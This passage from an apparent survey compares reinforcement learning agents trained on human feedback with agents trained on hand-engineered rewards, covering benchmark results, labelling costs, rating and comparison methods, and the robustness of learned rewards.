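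The agent can still learn a task when the prior is wrong. When Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the hand-written prior, so that it rewarded moving away from the button, the agent still learned to press the button every time. In a door-unlocking task, though, the agent learned more slowly with a reversed prior than with none.

A plausible prior can cause similar trouble. For a two-legged walker, GPT-5 wrote a reward that added points for speed, upright posture and height, so a walker that stood still at the right height earned half the maximum reward. The benchmark's own reward multiplies posture by a term that grows with speed, so a motionless walker earns much less. The correction first had to cancel the reward for standing still, and the agent learned more slowly than with a simple penalty for leaning over.

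Most of these experiments used synthetic labels. In the one test with people, five volunteers answered 400 comparisons of a robot arm opening a window. Agents trained with the prior learned faster and succeeded more often than agents trained by PEBBLE, an established method that learns the whole reward from comparisons.

The volunteers could see each clip's total coded reward, as a guide for close calls. Cao and colleagues report that in some comparisons most labellers still preferred the clip with the lower total, because a movement can score well and look clumsy or indirect. They give one example and do not say how often this happened. If it is common, synthetic labels, which nearly always favour the higher total, leave out some of what people would contribute.

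*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a similar method for finding loopholes in a hand-written reward. The method also learns a correction from comparisons, but the training discourages changes except where the written reward is too high and conflicts with people's choices. For the boat in CoastRunners, this would ideally lower the reward for circling in the lagoon and leave the rest of the score alone.

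### What a programmer still has to supply

TAMER+RL and GUIDE both need a program that detects when the agent has succeeded. Knox and Stone (2012) state that only the coded reward defines the best behaviour, and that the model of the trainer's feedback guides the agent towards it. Human feedback does not replace the engineered reward here even in the weakest sense, because the code still sets the goal.

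In return, human feedback lets the programmer write a much simpler reward. If feedback provides the shaping, the part that often went wrong in Booth and colleagues' study, the programmer only has to specify what counts as success. That is easy in Find Treasure because the game stores the treasure's location. A kitchen-tidying robot has no such signal unless somebody builds a detector for a tidy kitchen, and OpenAI's researchers had no signal at all for a good backflip.

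Residual reward models leave people with more control over the goal. They start with a coded reward as a first guess, and people's comparisons can overrule it, even when it rewards the wrong behavior. But someone still has to supply that guess, and the method saves labels only if the guess is good enough.

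## How agents trained on human feedback compare with agents trained on engineered rewards

Researchers have compared agents trained on human feedback with agents trained on engineered rewards since the early Tetris experiments. The results conflict, partly because many of the comparisons are set up in ways that favour one side.

### What a fair comparison needs

Most studies score both kinds of agent on the engineered reward, which favors the agent trained on it. If that reward measures speed, for example, a robot that people taught to run smoothly will lose to one that lurches slightly faster. An outcome that neither agent trained on, such as lap time or the share of successful landings, is a fairer measure.

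The engineered reward can also be a poor measure of the task. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of its authors rated videos of simulated robots on how fully each robot completed its task and how naturally it moved. On the walking and crawling tasks of the simulated-humanoid benchmark HumanoidBench, 9 of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted one robot to hop facing backwards and another to rock in place, and both earned comparable rewards. In a different benchmark, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

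The raters' judgements of task completion correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a robot arm, but at only 0.26 on HumanoidBench. Rater error may explain part of that gap, because it is hard to judge a stumbling robot's speed from a video. On such tasks, neither the coded score nor a person's impression is reliable by itself.

A fair comparison also needs labels from people. Experiments with synthetic labels show at most that a model can recover the engineered reward, not that researchers could do without it.

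Synthetic labels are still common. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) used 14 simulated tasks to test a new way to learn from comparisons. Most of the labels favored whichever clip contained actions that a trained expert agent was more likely to take. The expert had learned by reinforcement learning, so these labels still came indirectly from a reward.

For two of the tasks, ten people also answered 50 comparisons each per task. Each training run used a different person's answers, so the variation in results reflects differences between people as well as between runs. The best agent opened a door in 86% of attempts, compared with 74% for an agent that imitated recorded behaviour. Three other methods of learning from comparisons did worse than imitation. The human-label test included no agent trained on the engineered reward, so it doesn't show how close agents trained on human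 labels come to matching one.

Few studies involve enough people or enough runs. Christiano and colleagues' results with human labels, for instance, each came from a single run.

Finally, neither agent should get hidden help from episode endings, hand-picked features or instructions that restate the engineered reward. An agent that learns from recordings of a skilled agent may do well by imitation, whatever reward it receives.

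### A hundred crowd workers and thirty tasks

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) ran an unusually broad comparison in *Uni-RLHF*. They paid about 100 crowd workers, none with experience in reinforcement learning or robotics, to judge behaviour in 30 tasks from clips containing more than 15 million steps. The procedure was the same in 29 of the tasks.

1. The researchers took a dataset of recorded behaviour and left out its rewards.
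2. Workers compared 2,000 pairs of clips from it, each two to four seconds long.
3. A reward model learned from their answers and assigned a reward to every recorded step.
4. An algorithm learned a policy from these recordings without acting in the environment, which researchers call offline reinforcement learning.

The researchers repeated the training with synthetic labels and with the original engineered reward. They averaged three runs per result, but the runs shared one set of human labels, so the spread between runs does not measure how differently another group of workers would have judged.

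The team took several steps to reduce careless mistakes by crowd workers. Each worker received written criteria and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The team mixed in some comparisons it had already answered, discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold, and rewrote the task description when it noticed common errors. In a trial on a driving task, the examples and the filter each raised accuracy, and agreement with the researchers' labels reached 98%.

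The filters make the labels reliable, but they keep only labels that match the researchers' view of the task. In some tasks, the criteria were close to the engineered reward. For the Atari games Breakout, Enduro and Qbert, the researchers told workers that the clip with more points was better. These labels therefore test whether people can read a score off the screen, and provide little evidence about whether they could define the goal without one.

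The table shows average results for IQL, the most consistent of the three offline algorithms the team tried on the robot tasks. On those tasks, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, both measured by the engineered reward. The ranges cover two kinds of reward model.

| Tasks | Engineered reward | Synthetic labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, hopping and running robots, 9 datasets | 81.6 | 69.9–73.7 | 69.1–73.3 |
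| Four-legged robot in a maze, 6 datasets | 57.2 | 57.7–58.9 | 55.9–56.1 |
| Robot hand, 6 datasets | 28.6 | 19.3–23.1 | 21.1–22.1 |
| Driving, 3 tasks, success rate | 70% | 63% | 71% |

The row for the robot hand leaves out three datasets of expert behaviour, because Yuan and colleagues list no human labels for them.

Agents trained on human labels did most clearly worse than agents trained on the engineered reward when controlling walking, hopping and running robots. The engineered reward led to higher scores on seven of the nine datasets, though by less than three points on three of those seven. Agents trained on synthetic labels did about as well as those trained on human labels, so human error probably explains little of the gap.

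Scores depended heavily on the reward model. On one dataset of a hopping robot, agents trained on the engineered reward scored 97. Two reward models trained on the same 2,000 human answers gave very different results: agents scored 87 with a simple neural network and 23 with a transformer, a more elaborate one. The learning algorithm also affected scores. With CQL, another offline algorithm, agents averaged 78 on these robots with the engineered reward and only 50 to 56 with human labels. The team took its learning settings from an existing library, whose developers had presumably chosen them for engineered rewards. This may have put the learned rewards at a disadvantage.

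In the maze, the engineered reward is sparse, with 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Workers could reward progress towards the goal, which helped agents in GUIDE's maze games, but here agents trained on human feedback tied with those trained on the engineered reward. These agents probably needed less guidance to explore because the recordings already showed robots heading for goals.

The robot hand had to twirl a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. On the two pen datasets, agents trained on the engineered reward scored 78 and 83, while those trained on human labels scored at most 66 and 63. Agents failed at the door and hammer tasks with every source of reward, never scoring above 7.

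The driving results, which are measured by success rate instead of the engineered reward, are the most encouraging for human feedback. Agents trained on human labels succeeded in 70% of left turns across an intersection, compared with 53% for agents trained on the engineered reward. The engineered reward did better at cruising (71% vs. 62%) and slightly better when other cars cut in (85% vs. 80%).

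Yuan and colleagues built the driving reward themselves, which they say took a number of tweaks. It has eight terms, including 20 points for reaching the goal, −40 for a collision and −0.3 for every time step. As printed, if a car stops within 20 metres of the goal, one term awards it points equal to a fifth of the remaining distance in metres, so stopping 20 metres short earns more than stopping 5 metres short. That could be a misprint or a flaw in the reward.

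Workers received an ordered list of priorities instead. They first favored cars that reached the endpoint, then cars that stayed on the road without colliding, and only then compared speed and lane choice. The researchers still had to specify the task, but they didn't have to decide how many seconds of delay a collision was worth. A program could have applied the same list inside the simulator, but the researchers didn't test this, so it is unclear whether the gain at the left turn came from the workers' judgement or from the list.

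On Atari, the team used a different algorithm and the games' own scores.

| Game | Engineered reward | Synthetic labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 14.5 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Qbert | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |
| Enduro | 197 | 190 | 192 |
| Boxing | 78 | 62 | 65 |
| Breakout | 80 | 3 | 34 |

Yuan and colleagues say that agents trained on human labels performed comparably to agents trained on the engineered reward. That is fair for Pong, Qbert and Enduro but not for Breakout, even though the Breakout scores of agents trained on the engineered reward varied widely between runs. Agents trained on human labels did at least as well as those trained on synthetic labels in every game. Christiano and colleagues' human-trained agent had failed at Qbert, but it started from scratch, while Yuan and colleagues' agents learned from recordings of an agent that had already trained for 9 million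 steps.

### How good the engineered reward is

An agent trained on human feedback can also outperform one trained on an engineered reward because that reward is bad or suits a different algorithm. Designers usually adjust a reward until one agent learns well. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it does well with the algorithm its designer used but does worse than another reward across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

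Researchers trained four algorithms on each of 107 reward functions that people had written for the food-and-water grid. If some reward functions were simply better than others, their rankings should have been similar across algorithms. The rankings correlated at 0.25 for one pair of algorithms and between −0.08 and 0.13 for the other five. In 30 repeat runs, one reward function led to about 28 steps without hunger per 200-step episode with Double DQN and about 3 with A2C.

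Many participants also overfit their rewards. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had rejected an earlier one that gave at least four more steps without hunger per episode with at least one of three standard algorithms. Under Double DQN, one person's rejected reward produced about 28 such steps per episode, while the submitted one produced almost none. Testing several earlier rewards with three algorithms gave each participant many ways to count as overfitting, but chance is unlikely to explain differences that large.

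A study that pairs an existing engineered reward with a new algorithm may have a weak baseline. On popular benchmarks, the comparison may instead favor the engineered rewards, because researchers have spent years developing algorithms that work with them.

Papers often describe engineered rewards too incompletely for readers to check them. Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined ten papers on driving agents in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) and found that only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. All eight teams that explained how they designed their rewards had used trial and error.

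Engineered rewards are also improving now that language models can write them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports improving on the Reward Design Agent after trying only 24 variations. An agent trained on human feedback may therefore match one trained on a benchmark's own reward and still do worse than one trained on the best engineered reward.

### Tuning a reward by hand or learning it from the same preferences

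*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* comes closer than the other studies to comparing the two approaches on equal terms. In Lunar Lander, a simulated craft must land between two flags, and the reward is a weighted sum of eight features. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of clips. Eleven practitioners then saw 15 of those pairs and tried to choose weights that matched the expert's judgments.

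After every change, the participants saw the total reward that their weights gave each clip. Six of the eleven also saw an alignment score:

score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the expert agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only in the expert's judgement. If the reward agrees with the expert on 12 of 15 pairs and there are no ties, the score is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6. The score ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

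The researchers later trained agents on the participants' final weights. Agents landed on the pad 63% of the time with weights from people who had seen the score, and 20% of the time with weights from the five who had not. The second group's average and standard error are both 0.20, which is only possible if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four hardly ever did. Participants changed their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it. The groups are very small, and participants could not train agents as they adjusted the weights, which designers normally do. Still, the result suggests that even practitioners with advanced degrees find it hard to turn a preference into eight numbers.

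The researchers then had a program learn the eight weights from the expert's comparisons.

| Source of the weights | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|
| Five practitioners without the alignment score | 20% |
| Six practitioners with the score | 63% |
| Learned with the usual loss for comparisons | 50% |
| Learned with a loss based on the alignment score | 70% |
| The environment's default reward | 100% |

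Learning from the comparisons did about as well as people who had the score, and the version with the new loss clearly beat people who did not have it. However, the program had all 148 comparisons, while each person saw 15. The default reward beat everything else, so whether human feedback can match an engineered reward here depends on who engineered the reward.

The same study's results were less favorable to human feedback on Hopper and Reacher, two of the simulated robots that Christiano and colleagues used. Six or seven people had rated clips of each robot. The researchers converted each person's ratings into thousands of comparisons and trained a separate neural reward model for each person, with no hand-picked features.

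| Robot | Comparisons per person | Return with the engineered reward | Return with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | about 5,700 | 2,540 | 991–1,011 |
| Reacher | about 9,900 | −3.5 | −30.6 to −23.3 |

With only 700 comparisons, Christiano and colleagues came much closer than the newer study to the performance achieved with the engineered reward. But the labellers in their study kept judging new behaviour during training and had instructions that closely followed that reward, while the newer study took its labels from an existing dataset. Either difference could explain much of the gap between the two studies' results.

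A learned reward can also outperform an engineered one by using a better measure of the task. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the researchers ranked recorded drives by lap time and used 1,429 of the resulting comparisons to learn one weight, on the reward for progress along the track. The weight rose from its default of 1.0 to 7.0, and the average lap time fell from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds. No person judged the drives, and a designer might have found the same improvement by trying a few larger weights.

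### The missing test of equal effort

None of these studies compared similar groups of people spending the same amount of time writing a reward or giving feedback. The Lunar Lander study comes closest, but it does not report how long the expert spent on the 148 comparisons. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) did time people, but both of its methods involved writing rewards, either a separate one for each environment or a single one for all the environments together.

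OpenAI researchers spent two hours coding a reward function for a backflip and under an hour teaching an agent the same move through human feedback. This is only a rough comparison of the two methods, because the researchers did both jobs and judged the results themselves.

The table below lists the comparisons between agents trained on feedback from real people and agents trained on a coded reward. Human feedback has done best where the coded reward was sparse, training was short, or the researchers had recently written the reward themselves. It has usually done worse on established robot benchmarks with dense rewards, which are also the tasks where researchers measure success by the engineered reward itself.

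| Study | Task | Human feedback | Baseline | Outcome for human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone | Tetris | Live feedback over about five games | Programs trained on the game's objective | Ahead by game 3, far behind at the peak |
| Warnell and colleagues | Bowling | About 1,000 live signals in 15 minutes | Double DQN and A3C trained on the score | Far ahead after 15 minutes |
| Christiano and colleagues | Eight simulated robots | 700 comparisons per task | Standard rewards | Nearly level on average |
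| Christiano and colleagues | Seven Atari games | 5,500 comparisons per game | A3C trained on the score | Ahead in Enduro, mostly behind elsewhere |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two maze games | 10 minutes of ratings, added to the game's reward | Sparse game reward; hand-written dense reward | Ahead of the sparse reward, behind the dense one |
| Ji and Chen | Two maze games | 500 minutes of ratings from 50 people | Hand-written dense reward | Ahead |
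| Yuan and colleagues | Simulated robots | 2,000 comparisons per dataset | Standard rewards | Level in the maze, behind elsewhere |
| Yuan and colleagues | Five Atari games | 2,000 comparisons per game | Game score | Ahead in one, level in two, behind in two |
| Yuan and colleagues | Three driving tasks | 2,000 comparisons per task | The team's own eight-term reward | Level on average |
| *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* | Lunar Lander | 148 comparisons | Default reward; weights tuned by 11 practitioners | Behind the default, level with or ahead of the practitioners |
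| *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* | Hopper and Reacher | Thousands of comparisons per person, derived from ratings | Standard rewards | Far behind |

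## How human feedback is collected and what it costs

Several studies record how long people take to judge an agent's behaviour, so we can estimate how much work human feedback takes even without a test that compares it with reward design at equal effort.

### A labelling session

In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task. The contractors booked a slot and viewed a series of clip pairs on a web page. Those labelling an Atari game first had to play it for five minutes, because it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about.

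The labellers' main instruction was to pick the clip in which better things happen, judging only what they could see in it and ignoring how many lives the agent had left and which level it had reached. They were to treat a clip as average if the agent was already dead when it began, but as definitely bad if it showed the agent dying. These rules suit the reward model, which is built on the assumption that each choice depends on the rewards within the two clips. A labeller who favoured an agent for its spare lives would be crediting the clip with something that had happened earlier.

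The contractors answered with the arrow keys and had to keep the answer "can't tell" for clips that truly confused them.

Very short clips saved people little time, so Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length beyond which the time people spent on each clip grew in proportion to its length.

Labelling for an Atari game, as for the robotics tasks, was most frequent at the start. The first 500 comparisons showed the behaviour of an untrained agent, and after 50 million frames the planned labelling rate was an eleventh of its starting value.

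Later researchers gave their labellers more preparation, in addition to filtering out careless answers as Yuan and colleagues did. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed people videos of good and bad behaviour beforehand and offered practice runs. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained each participant for half an hour before about 40 minutes of labelling.

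### The price of an Atari run

Christiano and colleagues calculated in a footnote what one Atari run cost. Collecting about 5,000 labels took five hours, at 3.6 seconds per label, and five hours of work at the US minimum wage costs about $36. The agent trained for about a day on a machine rented for $700 a month, which adds roughly $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, since computing already cost about as much as labeling.

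That conclusion depends on the wage. In the table, only the pay changes, while the five hours and the $25 of computing stay fixed. The two higher rates are assumptions for an ordinary annotator and a specialist.

| Hourly pay | Labels for one run | Labels compared with computing |
|---|---|---|
| $7.25 (minimum wage) | $36 | 1.5 times |
| $20 (assumed) | $100 | 4 times |
| $100 (assumed) | $500 | 20 times |

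Kompatscher and colleagues gave each participant, all of whom had at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning, a €30 voucher for about two hours. Five hours would cost €75 at that rate, but a study voucher is not a market wage. For tasks that only a doctor or an engineer can judge, labels could easily become the main expense, which would make methods that need fewer of them very valuable.

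The footnote also counts only the time spent labelling, not recruiting, writing instructions or building the web page. It also covers only one run. The labels came from clips of one agent as it learned, so averaging over five independent runs, as researchers usually do with synthetic labels, would have taken about 25 hours of human time per game.

### How much one answer can convey

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, or about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) if ties are allowed. Without ties, a person who answers every five seconds provides at most 720 bits an hour. The 5,500 comparisons used to train each Atari agent contain at most 5,500 bits, or less than 700 bytes.

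The real figure is lower, because some answers are easy to predict. If the reward model gives one clip a probability p of winning, the answer carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 when p is 0.5 but only 0.53 when p is 0.88. Mistakes reduce it further. If people choose the wrong clip at random in a fraction e of cases, an answer conveys at most 1 − H(e) bits about which clip is better. At an error rate of 12.8%, which Kompatscher and colleagues measured for ordinary comparisons, that is 0.45 bits, or about 320 an hour.

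A pass-or-fail software test also gives at most one bit per attempt, but a computer can run millions of tests.

People supply too few bits of feedback to specify a reward model in detail. Christiano and colleagues used networks with more than 4,000 adjustable weights for simulated robots, and people supplied at most about 700 bits per task. The rest depends on how the network generalises, for example by giving similar situations similar rewards. This works well for a runner whose speed is one of the network's inputs. It is riskier when the network treats two situations as similar but people would not.

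### Ratings or comparisons

A rating can carry more than one bit, up to log₂ n for a scale with n levels, and requires the person to watch only one clip. Ratings can also show that both clips in a pair are bad, which a comparison cannot.

White and colleagues tested ratings against comparisons with 20 people who had never seen the tasks. Seven trained the Cheetah to run, seven trained a swimming robot and six taught the Hopper a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes making comparisons, in random order. On average, they gave 14.03 ratings a minute and made 8.7 comparisons a minute. On the Cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips were often very similar.

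Raters in this study could only choose good or bad, so each rating, like each comparison, carried at most one bit. The limit was therefore 842 bits an hour for ratings and 522 for comparisons. Ratings had the advantage only because they were faster.

On the Cheetah task, agents trained on ratings did about as well as agents trained on comparisons, and on the Swimmer task they did as well or better. Participants found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging, yet they liked the two methods equally. In a separate test on Cheetah, one of the researchers tried rating scales with two to eight levels, and those with three to seven worked best. When a scale has too many levels, they are hard to define and use consistently.

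A reward model also needs a way to learn from ratings. White and colleagues' model adds up the predicted rewards in each clip and divides the range of totals into classes, so that each class holds as many clips as the person put there. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, object that this pulls every clip towards the middle of its class, although some "good" clips are better than others. Their method, R4, uses only the order of the classes. It draws one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted total and penalises the squared difference between rank and rating. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, then

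loss = [(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 = 0.67

Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so they provide no useful gradient for training the model. R4 therefore uses smoothed ranks. For instance, totals of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 get ranks of about 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5 instead of 1, 0 and 2.

Eight people gave 100 ratings each on one or both of two robot tasks. They could use as many rating levels as they liked, and used between 4 and 12. With the same ratings, agents trained through R4 learned significantly faster and reached higher returns than those trained through White and colleagues' method. Participants rated their workload 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. They didn't try comparing clips, so the score shows that rating clips is bearable but not that it is easier than comparing them.

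### Comparing groups of clips

Kompatscher and colleagues tried to speed up comparisons by letting people judge many clips at once. Their program sorts clips of the agent's recent behaviour into groups of similar movements and shows the groups in a circular chart. The user picks two groups, removes any clips that don't fit and says which group is better. If one group has five clips and the other has three, the program turns the answer into five comparisons, enough to include every clip at least once. Using all 15 possible pairs had often left agents stuck on poor behaviour.

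Ten people who used reinforcement learning in their work tried both the pairwise and the group comparison tools on the Hopper task, with 21 minutes of labelling each. They produced 86.7% more comparisons with groups than with pairs, and their error rate was 10.8% with groups and 12.8% with pairs. The resulting agents averaged a return of 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, but with ten participants this difference was not statistically significant. Users liked the overview the group tool gave them, though some found it more mentally tiring.

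The 86.7% overstates the gain in information, because one decision about two groups produces several comparisons that are not independent. In a simulation in the same paper, for example, groups did worse than pairs when the program chose the groups and both methods were limited to the same number of comparisons. Groups did best when a simulated user who knew the true rewards chose them to cover the whole range from bad behaviour to good. Real people have to find such groups by looking.

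### Getting more out of each label

The 2017 method wasted labels in two ways. It first asked people about an untrained agent's random movements, which told them little about the task. Its learning algorithms also used each stretch of experience only once, so training took a long time and people had to keep answering questions throughout.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, addressed both problems. Before anyone gives feedback, their agent explores by itself for about 10,000 steps. It earns a reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen,

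r = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour)

where the neighbours are states stored in memory. The agent soon tries many different movements, and people have something worth comparing. Afterwards it keeps all its experience. Whenever new answers change the reward model, the program recalculates the reward for every stored step, so that the agent can learn from old behaviour under the latest reward.

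In three walking and running tasks, this agent matched one trained on the engineered reward, using 1,400 synthetic labels. A new version of the 2017 method did worse than its own baseline trained on the engineered reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. Tests on the Quadruped, a four-legged robot, showed that both changes helped.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel also labelled clips themselves. They taught the Hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons, or about four minutes of answering at five seconds each. Christiano and colleagues had used 900. The ratio of 18 to 1 is only a rough guide, because the researchers gave the feedback in both cases and neither team reported looking for the smallest number of comparisons that would work.

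Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, used the agent's unlabelled experience to improve the reward model. Part of their network learns to predict what will happen after each action, which requires no human labels. The reward model builds on that part, so it can treat actions with similar results alike. They state that on three tasks, 50 labels worked as well as 500 did with existing methods, but their results only partly support this. The table gives the agent's return as a share of the return an agent got with the engineered reward, averaged over training. The ranges cover two versions of the method.

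| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | Metcalf and colleagues, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.21 | 0.62–0.66 | 0.74 |
| Quadruped | 0.38 | 0.31–0.65 | 0.56 |
| Cheetah | 0.35 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.86 |

The improvement with 50 labels is large on two of the tasks, but only one version, on one task, beat PEBBLE with 500 labels. All the labels were synthetic, and robot-arm tasks needed far more of them. A person would need about 14 hours to provide the 10,000 labels used for the button-pressing task. With that many, one version did no better than PEBBLE (0.65 against 0.66) and the other failed to learn.

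### Choosing what to ask

Choosing the most informative pairs should also save labels, but choosing pairs on which the reward models disagreed did not reliably help in the 2017 experiments. Lee, Smith and Abbeel tested this rule and another that picks pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50–50. Both beat random choice on the Quadruped task, but neither helped on the simpler Walker and Cheetah tasks.

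One possible reason is that H(p) is highest when p is 0.5, where the answer is hardest to predict, but p may be 0.5 because the two clips are equally good. The person's choice is then close to random and teaches the model little. Such pairs may also take longer to judge, as White and colleagues found with similar clips of the Cheetah.

Another reason is that a reward model can be uncertain about situations that don't matter. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, studied which steps in a fixed set of recordings are worth labelling. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that

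loss in return ≤ (a term fixed by the recordings) + c × √(average squared uncertainty about the reward)

where the average covers the situations that the best policy would visit. Labels can reduce only the second term, and a label on a situation that a good agent never gets into may not reduce it at all. Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so their method favours steps that are uncertain and that also lead towards situations the current model rates highly. It came close to the results of full labelling with few labels. These labels were exact reward values, though, and people can't usually provide those.

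Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use a person's demonstrations to decide what the robot should ask. Someone showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may avoid a laptop but forget about the distance to a bystander. Their program detects which features the demonstrations covered poorly and starts with no assumptions about them. It then asks about pairs of movements that differ in those features and tells the person what to pay attention to. In simulation, starting this way beat standard active questioning by up to 30.8% with few questions. In a user study, the starting point and the explanations each helped significantly. The method needs a list of possible features, such as distance to the laptop, so a programmer or a language model still has to supply some knowledge of the task.

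### Mistakes and fatigue

The error rates of 10.8% and 12.8% came from people with experience in the field, working on a simple task for 21 minutes at a time. Some of these errors may not have been carelessness, because someone could follow the instructions exactly and still be marked wrong. Kompatscher and colleagues reused the 2017 instructions for the Hopper (movement to the right first, then height) but counted an answer as wrong if it contradicted the engineered reward, which has other terms.

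People also differ in how they judge. Participants in Kharyal and colleagues' study often gave different ratings to clips with similar engineered returns, and some used a rating level only once. One of White and colleagues' 14 runners and swimmers gave ratings that produced a very poor agent, perhaps because that person had misunderstood the task. Experiments with synthetic labels don't reveal such problems. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024 that found researchers had tested fewer than half of their preference-learning algorithms on people other than themselves.

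Fatigue is harder to assess, because these studies didn't track how accuracy changes over a working day. White and colleagues, whose participants had a ten-minute break between half-hour sessions, call it an open problem. One expert in Kompatscher and colleagues' study found ordinary comparisons "slightly boring and repetitive".

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ARM*, report how many samples each annotator labelled in an eight-hour shift. Their two-armed robot takes a towel from a pile, flattens it, folds it and puts it in a box. Each annotator labelled 100 samples a shift under an older procedure, which required marking where each stage of the task began and ended, and 250 when they only had to say whether the robot was making progress, going backwards or standing still. Five annotators took part. At 250 a shift, each sample takes 115 seconds to label, so a sample is presumably a whole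 attempt at the task, which lasted 74 seconds on average.

The simpler labels did not make the robot worse. A reward model trained on them scored the recorded attempts, and the robot learned mainly from the parts that scored well. It succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 78.5% for a version based on the older labels and 62.1% for plain imitation. The versions with simpler and older labels also differed in how the robot used the scores. With that held the same, the robot succeeded 92.3% of the time with the simpler labels and new reward model.

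### Set against the cost of writing a reward

The table puts the studies on one scale, again assuming pay of $20 an hour.

| Judgement | Seconds each | Cost each |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of short clips, contractors (Christiano and colleagues) | 3–5 | 1.7–2.8 cents |
| Comparison of short clips, newcomers (White and colleagues) | 6.9 | 3.8 cents |
| Good-or-bad rating of a short clip (White and colleagues) | 4.3 | 2.4 cents |
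| Progress labels for a towel sample (Mao and colleagues) | 115 | 64 cents |
| Stage boundaries for a towel sample (Mao and colleagues) | 288 | $1.60 |

The time a judgement takes depends on how much behaviour a person has to watch. If a second or two is enough to judge a robot's gait, the length of the run doesn't matter. But if people must watch a whole attempt to judge it, viewing time grows with the length of the task. Comparing 700 pairs of 74-second attempts at folding a towel would take about 29 hours at normal speed. If each attempt lasted an hour, it would take 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks. People could shorten this by judging only the result, such as a photograph of the folded towel, if the result shows everything they care about. They could also leave some of the judging to an AI model.

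Once an engineered reward works, a computer can apply it to an hour of behaviour as easily as to a second, so it doesn't need more human effort as the amount of behaviour grows, unlike human feedback. However, people must write a new reward for each task. The effort this takes is poorly documented, and the two hours OpenAI spent on its backflip formula is one of the few figures available. Rewards for real robots may also require buying hardware. Lee, Smith and Abbeel mention projects that used accelerometers to detect an opening door and thermal cameras to detect pouring.

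Labelling time also rises with the number of tasks, but each short task needs only brief instructions and an hour or so from people without special training. At five seconds per answer, 700 comparisons for each of 100 short tasks would take about 97 hours. If each hand-written reward took two hours, as the backflip formula did, 100 of them would take a skilled programmer 200 hours, plus the training runs needed to test them. But if people had to watch each attempt at an hour-long task in full, 700 comparisons for that one task would take as much time as eight months of a programmer's work on the reward.

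## Whether a learned reward holds up under heavy optimisation

A reward model scores millions of steps that nobody has judged. Its mistakes do little harm while the agent's behaviour resembles that in the labelled clips. But training pushes the agent towards whatever the model scores highest, including behaviour whose score is too high.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible behaviours. The reward model is roughly right about 990 of them and badly overrates the other ten, because nothing like them appeared in the labelled clips. If the agent tries ten behaviours at random and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, it has about a 10% chance of finding an overrated one. If it tries 300, the chance is 95%. A reward model that is accurate on average and works well with a weak optimiser can therefore still fail with a strong one.

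### Nine Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined comparisons with demonstrations and tested how well learned rewards hold up under long training.

1. An expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each game.
2. The agent learned to imitate the recordings.
3. A judge compared 500 pairs of clips of the agent's play, each 1.7 seconds long, and a reward model learned from the answers.
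4. The agent trained for 50 million steps on the predicted reward, while continuing to learn from the recordings. After every 100,000 steps the program drew new clips for the judge and updated the reward model.

The full schedule used 6,800 labels, which would take about nine hours at the researchers' assumed rate of 750 an hour. Shorter schedules used 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. Most runs used synthetic labels.

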